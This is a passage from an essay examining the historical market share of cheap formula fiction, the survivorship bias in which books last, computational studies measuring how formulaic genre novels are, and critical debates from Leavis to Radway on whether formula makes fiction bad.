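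The longest run of figures for a single genre comes from the Romance Writers of America, a trade association. *The Data Does Not Exist to Support "Romance is a Billion Dollar Industry"*, from the podcast Shelf Love, traces their origin. In a 1994 article, *Publishers Weekly* multiplied an estimated 177 million romances sold in 1992, or 48.6% of mass-market sales, by a price of about $5 to get $885 million. The association quoted that figure in advertisements it bought in the magazine, and later produced its own yearly reports. When it had to change its data sources, the reported size of the market jumped. Romance once appeared to lose $400 million in sales over two years, which Shelf Love thinks was more likely due to the change in method than to a real decline. None of the reports included self-published romances.

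Even taken at face value, the association's figures show different trends depending on what romance is measured against. Romance rose from 48.6% of mass-market sales in 1992 to 58.2% in 1999, but its share of all popular fiction barely changed, going from 37.1% in 1995 to 38.8% in 1999. The periods differ a little, but the main reason for the contrast is that mass-market paperbacks were losing market share to other formats, so romance made up more of a shrinking category.

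Romance was also becoming less cheap. Hardcover romances made up 5.5% of adult popular fiction sales in 1996 and 11.1% in 1999, according to the same *Publishers Weekly* article. Torstar, the owner of Harlequin, cut its list from 860 books to 733 in 1999, while the number of romances from all publishers rose by 560. On the plainest reading of these figures, I calculate that Torstar's share of romance titles fell from about 44% to 29% in one year. Using romance's market share as a stand-in for cheap formula fiction would miss these changes.

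More recent data from BookScan, which has tracked American print sales since 2004, show that shares can change quickly. Publishers Weekly's *Print Book Sales Rose 8.9% in 2021* (2022) estimates that BookScan captures about 85% of those sales. Adult fiction rose from about 18% of all print copies sold in 2020 to 21% in 2021. In 2022, adult fiction sales grew by another 8.5%, while romance sales grew by 52.4%, according to Publishers Weekly's *Romance Books Were Hot in 2022* (2023). On those figures, romance's share of adult fiction grew by two fifths in a year, so a share of 13% would have become about 18%.

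Some of that change depends on what counts as a romance. Colleen Hoover led the list of bestselling romances in 2022, but Shelf Love points out that most of her novels aren't romances by the traditional definition. Some of it was also a change of format, since NPD found that e-book sales of romance had fallen by 16% while print sales soared. Even so, these numbers don't look steady from one year to the next.

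The record therefore supports a weaker claim than the baseline argument requires. Cheap popular fiction was a large business at every date in the table, and where someone calculated its share of a market, the share was usually large too. "Always large" is a reasonable summary, though it rests on only a handful of dates. There is no evidence here that the share stayed constant, and it varied a good deal in the one genre with percentages for several years.

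### What pushed it up and down

A steady share would also be surprising because the business depended so much on costs and laws, such as copyright, that had nothing to do with readers' taste. Until 1891, American law gave foreign authors no protection, so a New York publisher could reprint a new British novel without paying for it. In the 1870s and 1880s, several firms sold such reprints in numbered "libraries" for ten or twenty cents. These books were as cheap as dime novels, but many were by the most admired novelists of the day. When Congress let foreign authors claim copyright, publishers lost their free supply of new British fiction, and a story by someone like William Wallace Cook became a better bargain by comparison.

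From 1885, the American post office carried periodicals for one cent a pound, much less than it charged for books. Publishers of dime novels numbered and dated their stories so that each could be mailed as an issue of a weekly. Postal officials objected that these were books, and in 1912 the Supreme Court agreed. A magazine containing several stories still qualified for the low rate, which gave publishers a reason to prefer magazines. Street & Smith had already replaced one of its five-cent weeklies, about the schoolboy heroes Frank and Dick Merriwell, with *Top-Notch Magazine* in 1910. Mullen, who records the change, doesn't say whether postage was a reason for it.

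The pulps also depended on cheap paper made from wood. *The Argosy*, usually regarded as the first of them, offered 192 pages of fiction for ten cents. According to Wyn's 1935 letter, the industry spent about $1.5 million a year on paper, roughly as much as it paid all its writers. With printing, artwork and engraving, the costs he lists come to about $5.5 million, so doubling the price of paper would have raised them by more than a quarter. The publisher of a two-dollar hardcover could absorb a rise in paper prices more easily than the publisher of a ten-cent magazine.

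Then the pulps disappeared. EBSCO's *Pulp magazines in the 1950s* attributes this to competition from paperbacks, comic books and television. In Locke's timeline, Superman first appeared in 1938, modern American paperbacks in 1939 and regular commercial television in 1948, and Street & Smith closed its remaining pulps in 1949, just as sales of television sets took off. Readers who switched from detective pulps to detective paperbacks were still reading formula fiction, though historians count the two formats separately. Television westerns were formulaic too, but people who switched to them had left the fiction market.

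We have no measurements of formula fiction's share of publishing before and after any of these changes, so we can't say how much each one moved it. Some also raised the share while others lowered it. If the share was similar in two distant decades, that would be a coincidence of laws, prices and inventions, and a poor basis for predicting what happens when writing a novel costs almost nothing.

### Why the past looks better than it was

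Literary historian Franco Moretti's essay "The Slaughterhouse of Literature" (2000) gives the best-known explanation of why the literature of the past looks so good despite the amount of cheap fiction published. Moretti starts from how few books last. About 25,000 new novels appeared in Britain in the nineteenth century, and he estimates that some 200 of them, less than 1%, are still taught or studied.

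Moretti thinks ordinary readers do most to decide which books are forgotten. They buy one book and ignore its rivals, publishers keep the favourite in print, and schools and universities later choose from what is left. To see what readers were choosing, he compared Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories with forgotten detective stories from the same period. Many of the forgotten stories had no clues, or had clues that played no part in solving the crime. Doyle used clues more consistently, and Moretti argues that readers came to prefer stories that did this, without necessarily being able to say why. He also found that even Doyle had only partly mastered the technique, since he often failed to give readers the clues they would need to solve the case themselves.

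This kind of filtering, usually called survivorship bias, makes comparisons with the present unfair. In a hypothetical year, publishers bring out 1,000 novels, and 900 are weak. A century later, ten are still in print, nine of them good. A reader who knows only those ten will think 90% of that year's novels were good, when only 10% were. Nobody has had time to sort the novels of 2026 in the same way, so readers still see the weak ones along with the good ones.

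Riddell and Betancourt estimate that 40,000 to 63,000 new British novels were published between 1789 and 1919. They compared that estimate with the number still in print and concluded that fewer than 1% remain in print, possibly only half of 1%.

But the forgotten 99% weren't all bad. Riddell and Betancourt estimate that men wrote between 40% and 58% of the new novels in that period, but they wrote 71% of the ones still in print. Novels from the 1860s are also over-represented among the survivors. Unless men wrote much better novels than women, and novelists in general wrote better in the 1860s, something besides quality helped determine which books lasted. Mullen makes a similar point about the early pulps, which historians often dismiss as low-grade. Many of their authors also wrote for respectable magazines, and H. G. Wells's *Tono-Bungay* first appeared in America in a pulp.

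Popularity doesn't protect a book for long either. In *Popularity/Prestige*, Porter (2018) plotted 1,406 authors by their number of Goodreads ratings and the number of scholarly articles about them. The plot shows who has readers now, but Porter warns that very popular authors often fade, and that even J. K. Rowling might rank lower in 200 years. Cheap fiction is especially likely to fade because it had many buyers but few scholars whose job was to keep reading it after those buyers died.

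Editors also filtered fiction before publication. Wyn estimated that pulp editors could use about 1% of the manuscripts they received, which meant returning some 10 billion words a year. Rejected pulp stories have left even less trace than forgotten published ones, so the published record can't show how much weak fiction people wrote.

### What the libraries and lists leave out

For historians who want to look past the famous books, cheap fiction is the part most likely to be missing from their sources, and some of it is excluded by definition. *What Library Digitization Leaves Out* (Riddell and Bassett, 2020) counts a work of prose fiction as a novel only if it has at least 90 pages. That rule is sensible for the 1830s, but it would exclude every 64-page Heftroman and most of the later dime novels.

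Riddell and Bassett tested whether the novels anyone can now read online are typical of those published at the time. They searched four big digital libraries for all 94 novels first published in the British Isles in 1838 and a random sample of 32 from 1836, and found 84% of them. They found 95% of the novels by men in two or three volumes, but 68% of the single-volume novels by women. Multivolume publication carried more prestige, and Riddell and Bassett compare the difference to that between hardcovers and paperbacks today. Most of the missing novels probably survive in print, but a researcher who downloads everything available will get too large a share of prestigious novels.

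The gap widens in the twentieth century. In *NovelTM Datasets for English-Language Fiction, 1700-2009*, Underwood, Kimutis and Witte tried to find all the English-language fiction in HathiTrust, a digital library of 17 million volumes, most of them from American academic libraries. More than half of the fiction from before 1900 wasn't labelled as fiction in the catalogues, so they trained a computer model on books that people had sorted by hand. The model identified novels and stories by features such as word choice, punctuation and the number of words on a line. It found 210,305 volumes, which came to 138,164 items after duplicates were removed as far as possible.

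Underwood and colleagues checked how complete their collection was. HathiTrust holds just over half of the fiction titles that *Publishers Weekly* mentioned in the nineteenth century, and under a quarter of those it mentioned in the twentieth. Their model also missed between 9% and 14% of the fiction in HathiTrust. They left out magazines, so the collection includes pulp magazine stories only if they were later reprinted in books.

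Underwood and colleagues drew seven lists from the collection, including one of frequently reprinted titles and one with equal numbers of men and women. Many long-term trends looked nearly the same in all seven. That is reassuring for studying how fiction changed over two centuries, but less helpful for estimating how much cheap fiction there was, because all seven lists come from the same collection.

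Booklets fared even worse. Weiland explains that private collectors in Germany began to archive and list old Heftromane in the 1960s, and that most of the writing about the booklets' history comes from these collectors, not from universities. They often started with a series they had loved as children, so a series that nobody remembered fondly was less likely to be collected.

### How many novels are there?

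With so much missing, it would help to know the size of the whole. Fredner (2017), in *How many novels have been published in English?*, tried to work it out from commercial data, and his method shows why nobody has a firm figure:

1. He looked up new English-language books in Bowker's Books in Print, a trade database. For 2015 it listed 2,714,409, of which 8.2% were fiction. Over about sixteen years, the average was roughly one in ten.
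2. A Google Books search suggested about 189 million books in English. A tenth of that is 18.9 million works of fiction.
3. He read through 500 of Bowker's fiction records. After removing duplicates, children's books and books about fiction, he had 128 that might be novels, or about a quarter.
4. A quarter of 18.9 million is about 4.8 million.

Fredner claims only that the total is nearer to 5 million than to 500,000 or 50 million. Every step of the estimate could be badly off. Fiction's share of new books in Bowker's data fell from 16.3% in 2004 to 2.5% in 2010, probably because of a surge in print-on-demand reprints or a change in how Bowker counted. He admits that applying the recent average to earlier centuries is a guess. Reprints are a particular problem. The database credits Henry James with 14,829 books of fiction, though the standard modern edition of his novels contains 23.

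If there are about 5 million novels in English, the 138,164 items in HathiTrust's fiction list are less than 3% of them. If there are only 2 million, the list covers about 7%. A library collection this incomplete can be very useful for studying novels, but it can't show what proportion of them were formulaic.

Suppose a collection holds a quarter of the novels from some period, close to the highest figure for HathiTrust's coverage of the twentieth century, and 40% of them are formulaic. The share among all the period's novels would be 10% if none of the missing ones were formulaic and 85% if all of them were. Academic libraries bought less popular fiction than other kinds, so the true share is probably above 40%, but a researcher can't tell from the collection how far above.

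## How formulaic are the books when someone measures them?

Even an incomplete collection of novels can show how similar its books are. Researchers now measure this by using computers to count words, phrases, sentence patterns and events in hundreds or thousands of novels. Some of these counts support the claim that cheap fiction is formulaic, but others are evidence against it.

The largest study, *Makroanalytische Untersuchung von Heftromanen* (Jannidis, Konle and Leinen, 2019), compared 9,000 German Heftromane (booklet novels) from 2009 to 2017 with 500 novels by winners and nominees of literary prizes. Critics in the 1970s and 1980s had studied small samples of booklets and concluded that they were much alike, with a smaller vocabulary, shorter sentences and simpler grammar than serious literature. Jannidis and colleagues could check this against far more text because publishers deposit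 their digital booklets with the German National Library.

### Settings and themes

The booklet genres were easy to tell apart. Jannidis and colleagues counted how often each of the 8,000 most common nouns appeared in each booklet, then trained a program to guess the genre from those counts. The program scored 0.94 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines how often its labels were right with how many of each genre's booklets it found. When small genres counted as much as large ones, it scored 0.90. A second program, which used the 2,000 most common words of any kind as a measure of style, did slightly worse.

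The words most typical of each booklet genre mostly referred to characters, objects and settings, such as sailors, princes, senior doctors and mountain forests, and they fit together as a reader would expect. The words most typical of the prize-level novels were no more related to each other than words picked at random. Booklets in a genre therefore share a stock of people and places, unlike the literary novels.

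That fits part of Cawelti's definition of a formula, but it's weak evidence that the stories are interchangeable. A program can recognise a western by the word "bridle" because westerns need horses, but the word doesn't show whether the story is stale. Some genres also consist largely of one series. The science fiction booklets, for example, are dominated by a long-running space opera, so the program may partly be recognising that series.

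English-language novels show a similar pattern. *Computing the Formal and Institutional Boundaries of Contemporary Genre and Literary Fiction* (Johnson, 2025) compared 661 romances, mysteries and science fiction novels with 191 novels that won or were shortlisted for literary prizes, all published between 2001 and 2021. It measured how much the groups differed in content (what the books are about) and style (how they are written), on a scale where zero means no difference. The three genres differed from each other more in content (0.29) than in style (0.16), while literary and genre fiction differed more in style (0.14) than in content (0.05).

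In a follow-up, Jannidis, Konle and Leinen, in *Thematic complexity*, asked how many different themes a single novel contains. Themes are hard to count directly, so they measured how far each novel mixed the vocabularies of different genres:

1. A program sorted the words in the whole collection into 150 topics, each made up of words that tend to appear in the same texts.
2. The researchers worked out how much each genre used each topic. There were 14 genres, counting prize-level fiction as one.
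3. They used the topics in each novel to estimate its mix of genres.
4. They measured how even the mix was with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, and reversed it so that a higher score meant a broader novel.

In an invented example, a western that draws 95% of its genre vocabulary from other westerns would score low. A crime story that draws 40% from crime, 30% from medical novels and 30% from romance would score high.

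Prize-level fiction was among the broadest, as the researchers expected, but so were science fiction and crime booklets. Romance and adventure booklets were also fairly diverse, and war booklets were the narrowest. The method counts a theme only if one of the 14 genres uses it heavily, so a novel about a family of tax accountants might explore money, shame and old age without scoring as broad.

### The plot of a romance

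Words are much easier to count than events, so there is less evidence about plots. The most detailed comes from Konle and colleagues, who studied 950 German romance booklets. They took up H. Epstein's point, from a 1930 book on the *Frank Allan* detective booklets, that nobody would read the stories if they were all the same. A researcher therefore has to find out which parts stay the same and which vary.

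From earlier scholarship on romance, they put together a model of the plot with five elements:

1. The two main characters meet.
2. They fall in love.
3. An obstacle keeps them apart.
4. They declare their love to each other.
5. They end up happily together, often by marrying.

The first meeting and the happy ending have fixed positions. Everything between them can happen in any order and more than once. This plan is much looser than Lester Dent's.

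The researchers divided each booklet into scenes. They read 15 booklets closely and marked the scenes in which the lovers meet. In the same booklets, they marked phrases in which the heroine notices the hero's looks or character, feels a strong emotion or is drawn to him. They also marked declarations of love and happy endings in a larger group of booklets. Then they trained a language model on these examples and ran it on all 950 booklets.

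Two of the booklets show how much stories that fit the model can differ. Both could be summed up as "two people fall in love, something gets in the way, and it ends well", but they would be quite different to read. In *Verführung unter Palmen* (2008), a multimillionaire pays a florist to pretend to be his wife and scare off his ex-wife. The lovers are together in at least every third scene, and they don't declare their love until the happy ending. In *Melodie eines Sommers* (1964), a famous singer meets a man she loved years before, and they get back together in the first third of the story. She then falls into a coma, and they don't meet for 40 scenes.

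Konle and colleagues averaged the booklets and found a common emotional pattern. The heroine finds the hero attractive from the start. Her low opinion of his character improves as the story goes on, then briefly worsens shortly before the end. The researchers interpret this as the crisis before the happy ending. They also found clear differences between series, which the average hides. In two of Cora's series, heroines noticed the hero's body far more often than in two conventional series from Bastei.

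The plots depended more on the publisher than on the setting. Using only the plot information, a program identified which of the three publishers a booklet came from with an F1 score of 0.83. It was much worse at identifying the type of romance, and correctly identified only 2% of the medical romances. Cora and Bastei each had a medical series in the collection, with the same hospital and surgery settings but very different plots. Cora's romances keep the lovers together in almost every scene and leave little room for rivals or relatives. Konle and colleagues suggest that this focus on the couple may be part of the Harlequin formula, along with the sex scenes that scholars already associated with it.

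There seem to be several romance formulas, one for each publisher or even each series, within a very general one. How strictly authors follow the general one is less certain than it looks, because the researchers took the happy ending from existing definitions of the genre and designed their program on the assumption that every booklet has exactly one. The program also makes many mistakes, with an F1 score of 0.65 for finding happy endings and 0.47 for declarations of love.

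The measurements don't cover the obstacle, because there were too many kinds to mark up. Some come up often, such as a scheming rival, ambitious parents or a fear of getting hurt again. Without a count, we can't tell whether a regular reader meets a new problem every week or the same rival with a different name. This matters because most of the story is about the obstacle.

### Stock phrases

A novel can also be formulaic in its wording. Van Cranenburgh (2018), in *Cliché Expressions in Literary and Genre Novels*, defined a cliché expression as a fixed, familiar phrase that has lost its original meaning or effect through overuse. He admits that "overused" is a matter of cultural judgment, so instead of identifying clichés by frequency alone, he used a list of 6,641 Dutch expressions that two other writers had collected for a book on clichés.

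He turned the list into 5,771 search patterns, some with gaps that any word could fill, as in "No more [beer] for you!" Then he searched the 401 novels that Dutch readers bought and borrowed most between 2007 and 2012, some of them translations. His measure, cliché density, is the number of listed phrases per 10,000 sentences, so a long novel doesn't score higher just because it has more sentences.

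The number of clichés in a typical book is the density times the average number of sentences, divided by 10,000. For romance, that is 36.1 × 11,048 ÷ 10,000, or about 40.

| Type of novel | Novels studied | Average sentences per novel | Clichés per 10,000 sentences | Clichés in a typical novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary fiction | 161 | 7,768 | 18.4 | 14 |
| Suspense | 185 | 10,289 | 23.2 | 24 |
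| Romance | 40 | 11,048 | 36.1 | 40 |

A typical romance therefore has nearly three times as many listed clichés as a typical literary novel. This is partly because romances are longer, but they have about twice as many clichés per sentence. Romance writers also repeat themselves more. Even so, a typical romance has only 40 listed clichés in 11,000 sentences, or one in every 277, compared with one in every 543 for literary fiction.

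The count is certainly too low, because most of the phrases on the list are complete sentences from everyday speech. The most frequent were the Dutch for "Are you sure?", "Is that so?" and "What are you talking about?" A search for these will mostly miss the clichés that readers make fun of in romances, such as a description of the hero's piercing eyes in the middle of a longer sentence. It also catches phrases that a realistic character might well say, such as "Are you sure?", which turned up 307 times and which few readers would notice.

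Romances contain more dialogue than literary novels, but most of the difference in cliché density has some other cause. Across all 401 novels, dialogue makes up 34% of the sentences but 58% of the clichés, so clichés are about 2.7 times as common per sentence in dialogue as in narration. Dialogue accounts for 43% of the sentences in the romances and 28% in the literary novels. If that were the only difference, the cliché density of the romances would be roughly 18% higher, but it is 96% higher. Van Cranenburgh also concludes that literary authors use fewer clichés in the same amount of dialogue.

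In an online survey, about 14,000 people had rated novels they had read on a seven-point scale from "definitely not" to "highly" literary. Novels with a higher density of clichés tended to be rated less literary. The correlation was -0.48, so differences in cliché density account for about 23% of the variation in the average ratings. The correlation with readers' ratings of general quality was weaker, at -0.32.

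Neither figure shows that clichés caused the low ratings. The survey gave readers each book's author and title, so they may have rated some novels as less literary because of their reputation. J. J. Voskuil's *De buurman* was a striking exception, with a very high cliché density and a high literary rating. It consists largely of dialogue, and Voskuil is known for his realistic arguments, so he may well have used the clichés on purpose. Readers rated *Fifty Shades of Grey* the least literary of all the novels, but it had fewer clichés than others with similar ratings. Many novels with few clichés also got low ratings. A high density is therefore a fairly good sign that readers won't think a book literary, but a low density doesn't help much in predicting their rating.

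### Vocabulary and sentences

The critics of the 1970s and 1980s had weaker evidence for their claims about vocabulary. The usual measure of vocabulary is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a passage divided by the total number of words. "The dog chased the other dog" has six words but only four different ones, so its ratio is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. The ratio falls as a text gets longer because writers have to reuse common words, so a fair comparison needs passages of equal length. Jannidis and colleagues used passages of 10,000 words.

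Researchers found no fundamental difference between the booklets and the prize-level novels. Word length, a common measure of how hard a text is to read, didn't separate the groups either. The booklets differed more from each other than they did, on average, from the literary novels.

To test whether the booklets reuse the same sentence patterns, the researchers replaced every word with its part of speech and looked at sequences of three. "The old castle" and "a handsome surgeon" both become article, adjective, noun. These sequences were no more repetitive in the booklets than in the literary novels, though they should have been if booklet authors built their sentences from a few templates.

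Only one of the old claims about language clearly held up. Sentences were shorter and varied less in length in every booklet genre than in the literary novels. Two other studies also found shorter sentences in genre fiction. In Johnson's study, literary novels averaged 16.7 words a sentence and genre novels 13.9. In van Cranenburgh's collection, the averages were 13.4 for literary fiction, 11.3 for suspense and 11.5 for romance. In both English and Dutch, literary sentences were between a sixth and a fifth longer. Short sentences make a book easier to read, but an author can still use them to tell an original story.

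Johnson also found that literary novels were no slower than genre novels and had more linear narratives, although critics often describe literary fiction as slow and complex in structure, and genre fiction as fast and simple. The mysteries in her collection had the least linear plots, probably because a mystery tells the story of a crime and the story of its investigation together.

Jannidis and colleagues also rejected the idea that the booklets are especially homogeneous. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), a study of English-language fiction, found that prize-nominated novels by human authors were more alike than romances or bestsellers.

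### Forgotten novels of the nineteenth century

These collections are all from the last few decades, apart from an unknown number of reprints. Franco Moretti, who estimated how few nineteenth-century novels survive, later studied the forgotten ones with five colleagues at the Stanford Literary Lab. Their pamphlet, *Canon/archive* (Algee-Hewitt, Allison and colleagues, 2016), compares 263 works from a collection of well-regarded nineteenth-century fiction, which they call the canon, with 854 others, which they call the archive.

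They first measured redundancy, or how easily one can predict each word from the word before it. If a novelist always follows "Count" with "Goldstein", the second word gives the reader no new information, whereas the word after "the" does if many different words appear there. Algee-Hewitt, who designed the measure, explains in *Discourse, Design and Disorder* that he compares each text with the word combinations possible within that text, not in the whole language.

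The forgotten novels were clearly more redundant than the canonical ones. Three quarters of the canonical novels scored lower on redundancy than three quarters of the forgotten ones. Moretti and colleagues were a little disappointed, because this only confirmed what everyone already believed about why people stopped reading these books. Mohseni used other measures in a thesis and also found that canonical fiction was more variable.

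The type-token ratio gave the opposite result. In passages of 1,000 words, the forgotten novelists used a more varied vocabulary than the famous ones. Dickens, Austen and George Eliot all scored below the average for the collection.

Moretti and colleagues explain the contradiction by the kinds of word pairs each group preferred. Forgotten novelists liked labels and ready-made descriptions, such as "Uncle Gerard" and "iron will". A writer may use "iron will" a dozen times in a novel, which raises the novel's redundancy, but is unlikely to use it twice within 1,000 words. Canonical novelists more often wrote pairs such as "the kitchen", in which a very common word comes before one that keeps changing. Repeating "the" lowers the type-token ratio, but the pairs stay varied.

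The most repetitive passage in the collection is Hetty's confession in Eliot's *Adam Bede* that she abandoned her baby. She repeats the same few words because she can't stop hearing the child cry. The least repetitive is a long description of a country estate, with its laburnum, arbutus and Guelder-rose, from Edward Hawker's *Arthur Montague* (1850). It has 60 different words in every 100, and it is tedious to read. A low type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total) often means that the author is imitating speech, which the famous novelists did more than the forgotten ones.

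These results are weak evidence about formula, because redundancy and the type-token ratio measure how much a novel repeats itself, while a formula is something that many novels share. A writer could repeat "iron will" on every other page of an original story, or tell the same story as hundreds of other writers without repeating a phrase.

Moretti and colleagues admit that their choice of novels is another weakness. They had planned to use a random sample of published novels, but many were hard to find, and some libraries wanted between $1,000 and $20,000 to copy a single one. After months of waiting, they went ahead with the texts they already had. A forgotten novel also wasn't necessarily a cheap one, since plenty of respectable, expensive fiction has been forgotten.

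### Where the word fits

Cheap fiction is most clearly formulaic in its characters and settings. Its plots also appear formulaic, but the evidence covers only romance, where the formula fixes the beginning and end and leaves much of the middle open. Phrases are more formulaic in romance than in suspense, and the difference from literary fiction is real but involves a small part of the text. Themes are much more formulaic in war booklets than in crime or science fiction. The vocabulary and sentence patterns of the German booklets aren't formulaic, which is surprising because critics have often called the language of cheap fiction schematic.

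Konle and colleagues didn't apply their plot model to prize-winning novels, and it wouldn't make much sense to look for the stages of a romance in most of them, so we can't say whether literary plots are any less predictable. Lionel Shriver could be right that literary fiction follows rules of its own, and the finding that prize-nominated novels are relatively alike gives her claim some support.

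It is harder to show that cheap genre fiction has always been formulaic. The German booklets came out between 2008 and the early 2020s, the Dutch readers bought or borrowed their novels between 2007 and 2012, and Johnson's collection begins in 2001. Konle and colleagues left historical change out of their study because they couldn't date the reprints. None of these researchers measured Beadle's dime novels or the American pulps as a group. Someone could test the claim by comparing the same counts for a few hundred detective stories from 1895, 1935 and 1975. Until then, the evidence that the dime novels and pulps were formulaic is mainly what editors asked for and what writers said they did, such as the letters Cook received and the plan Dent published.

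## Does being formulaic make a book bad?

Counting nouns, scenes and stock phrases can show how alike a group of novels is. The second step of the baseline argument, that a formulaic book is a weak book, holds only if that likeness is also a fault. Critics have argued about whether it is since at least the 1930s, and those who thought formula was harmful mostly worried about its effect on readers.

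### The case against formula

Q. D. Leavis was a 26-year-old Cambridge critic when she published *Fiction and the Reading Public* in 1932. She collected figures on sales and libraries and sent a questionnaire to sixty popular novelists. Nearly half sent useful replies, according to The Spectator's review, *Fiction and its Readers* (1932). The review found her gloom a little premature but agreed that library customers kept asking for "another book like this". Edgar Rice Burroughs, the creator of Tarzan, was one of the novelists, and he asked her to treat his work fairly. Leavis printed his letter, then used a passage from *Tarzan of the Apes* as an example of bad writing.

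Matthew Surridge quotes Leavis's objections to popular fiction at length in Black Gate's *Q.D. Leavis, Edgar Rice Burroughs, and Fiction and the Reading Public*. She criticized clichés as "stock phrases to evoke stock responses". She argued that a popular novelist doesn't have to imagine a scene in detail, because a few familiar words will bring back a picture readers already have in their heads. She thought that reading of this kind was often "a form of the drug habit", that habitual daydreaming left people badly adjusted to life, and that magazine stories had spoiled the public for more serious novels.

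Leavis listed four reasons for reading novels: to pass the time, to get satisfactions that life doesn't provide, to get help with living, and to deepen one's experience. Surridge says she respected only the last. He thinks she undervalued imagination, and he finds her history weak, because she surveyed the fiction market of 1930 carefully but gave only an impressionistic sketch of the centuries before it. Her view also only partly supports the baseline argument. She thought formula fiction was bad and had been spreading for generations, whereas the argument depends on the share of weak books having stayed the same.

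The German philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, then in exile in the United States, made a more sweeping attack in *The Culture Industry* (1944). They wrote mostly about films, radio and popular songs, but counted magazines as part of the same system. In the art they admired, the details pull against the overall design, and the artist has to struggle to bring them together. They thought mass culture had abolished this struggle. Its details were "ready-made clichés to be slotted in anywhere", and the formula "replaces the work".

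Adorno and Horkheimer thought formulaic entertainment changed the audience too. Immanuel Kant had argued that the mind has to help organise what the senses take in, and they claimed that the entertainment industry now did this for its customers. In their view, people who had seen enough films knew at the start who would be rewarded at the end, reacted automatically, and lost some of their power to imagine anything else.

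They inferred this large claim about audiences from the films, without studying the people who watched them. They also said that Hollywood forgave Orson Welles for breaking its rules because calculated exceptions confirm the system. But if films that follow the rules and films that break them both support the theory, no film could count against it. Leavis had better evidence about the book trade, but sales figures and novelists' letters can't show how novels affect their readers.

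Some recent measurements fit these criticisms. Van Cranenburgh found that books with more clichés tended to get lower ratings for general quality, as Leavis would have expected, but cliché density accounts for only about 10% of the variation in those ratings.

The German romance booklets offer some support for Adorno and Horkheimer's view that companies sell nearly identical products under different labels. When Konle and colleagues used a program to sort the booklets into series by plot alone, it got all 46 novels from Cora's medical series wrong and assigned almost half of them to another Cora series. It did much better with the medical series from Cora's competitor Bastei, placing 57% of the novels correctly. The plots in Cora's different series may therefore be nearly interchangeable, at least in the few features the program used, but that isn't true of romance booklets in general.

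### Orwell and the boys' papers

George Orwell raised a different objection in "Boys' Weeklies" (1940), which examined ten cheap British story papers for boys, mainly the *Gem* and the *Magnet*. For about thirty years, each of these two had carried a long school story every week about boys who never grew older. In one recurring plot, a boy takes the blame for something another boy did and is too honourable to say so. Orwell found the style repetitive and estimated that one 125-word passage could be cut to about thirty words.

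Orwell was more concerned about the papers' politics, which he reduced to the assumptions that "nothing ever changes, and foreigners are funny." Chinese characters wore pigtails and were treacherous, and Italians ground barrel organs or carried daggers. Working-class characters were usually comic or slightly criminal, and nobody mentioned strikes or unemployment. Boys read the papers for the adventure and absorbed this outlook along with it. Orwell suspected this was deliberate, since most of the papers belonged to a large press group with links to the conservative *Daily Telegraph*.

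Orwell didn't think adventure stories had to have these politics. In Spain he had seen left-wing novelettes that looked and read much like the English ones, but if the police chased anarchists through the mountains, the story was told from the anarchists' side. His complaint is therefore about what publishers put into a formula, and a reader who agrees with him could still enjoy a formulaic adventure story.

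Charles Hamilton wrote most of the *Magnet* stories himself, under the name Frank Richards, and most of the *Gem* stories under another name. Orwell had wrongly assumed that no one person could have written thirty years of weekly stories. Hamilton published a reply to him, which David Friedman quotes at length in *George Orwell v Frank Richards*.

Richards argued that a boy who may be out of work at twenty gains nothing by worrying about it at fifteen. He wrote that happiness was the best preparation for misery, even if the happiness was an illusion. He thought a boys' author should entertain his readers and keep politics away from them. He also said that foreigners *were* funny, and gave Hitler and Mussolini as examples.

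His point about unemployment is reasonable, but his point about foreigners undermines his claim to have kept politics out. A boy who reads for years that foreigners are ridiculous learns something political, whether or not the author meant to teach it.

Neither man thought following a formula settled whether the stories were good. Orwell called Billy Bunter, the greedy schoolboy and the *Magnet*'s best-known character, "a real creation". He also thought newer papers such as the *Wizard* were technically better than the *Magnet*, with more variety and less padding, although they were just as formulaic.

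### What a writer can do with a formula

John Cawelti argued in his 1976 book that formula writing takes skills of its own. One is giving new life to a stereotype, as with Sherlock Holmes, who is the familiar cold reasoner but also plays the violin, takes cocaine and sinks into black moods. Another is inventing new twists of plot or setting that still fit the conventions. Readers who know the formula well can better appreciate both, much as someone who knows a song can hear what a particular singer does with it.

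For Cawelti, a formula writer shows skill in the details, which Adorno and Horkheimer thought were interchangeable. One way to test whether they are interchangeable is to change one. Ida Marsh, the heroine of the story invented to illustrate Lester Dent's plan, survives thanks to the rubber tubing in a piano. If she were a florist instead of a piano repairer, her escape would no longer make sense. When a writer works out a plot carefully, the details depend on one another, even if the formula requires the hero to nearly die in the last quarter.

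The best-known evidence that formulaic fiction can be well written comes from *Black Mask*, an American pulp magazine. Dashiell Hammett first published his novel *The Maltese Falcon* there, as a serial, in 1929 and 1930. Raymond Chandler sold the magazine his first detective story in 1933. Both writers are now in the Library of America, a series of standard editions of major American writers.

Chandler knew how restrictive the formula could be. He joked that a pulp writer who was stuck should have a man come through the door with a gun. He also remembered an editor cutting his description of a man walking into the shade of an awning because it held up the action. Chandler thought the editors had misjudged their readers, who cared more about description and dialogue than the readers themselves realised. His novels have plenty of gunmen, but people still read them largely for the prose.

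Two admired writers show that formula and quality can go together, but not how often they do. Hundreds of other people wrote for the pulps in those years, and most of them are forgotten. Chandler is also an odd example of cheap fiction, because readers paid pulp prices for his stories but he wrote much more slowly than a typical pulp writer. He spent about five months on his first *Black Mask* story, which was roughly 18,000 words long and earned him $180. William Wallace Cook, at his 1894 pace, would have needed little more than a week to write that much.

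### How romance readers choose

Ordinary formula books and their heavy readers make a better test than two famous exceptions. The American scholar Janice Radway studied such readers for *Reading the Romance*, published in 1984. They were customers of a bookshop assistant she called Dot, in a midwestern city she called Smithton. Knowt's *Women Read the Romance*, study notes on a 1983 article by Radway, reports that she did sixty hours of interviews in June 1980 and February 1981, spoke to sixteen of Dot's regular customers, and gave a questionnaire to 42. Most were married mothers, and 37% said they read five to nine romances a week.

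When Radway asked the women why they read, they talked about escape and having time to themselves, not about plots as she had expected. Some hid new books from their husbands. Dot said women used romances, like pills or drink, to cope with pressure, but she thought the books were harmless. Leavis had made almost the same comparison but thought such fiction was harmful.

Radway also cites the psychologist D. W. Harding, who noticed that critics use the word "escape" mainly for reading they already think has no merit of its own. If he is right, calling a book escapist only repeats a low opinion of it.

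The women chose their romances carefully, which suggests they wanted more than a quiet hour. Many relied on Dot, who wrote a newsletter advising bookshops on which new romances were good. Editors and authors also asked her to read books before publication.

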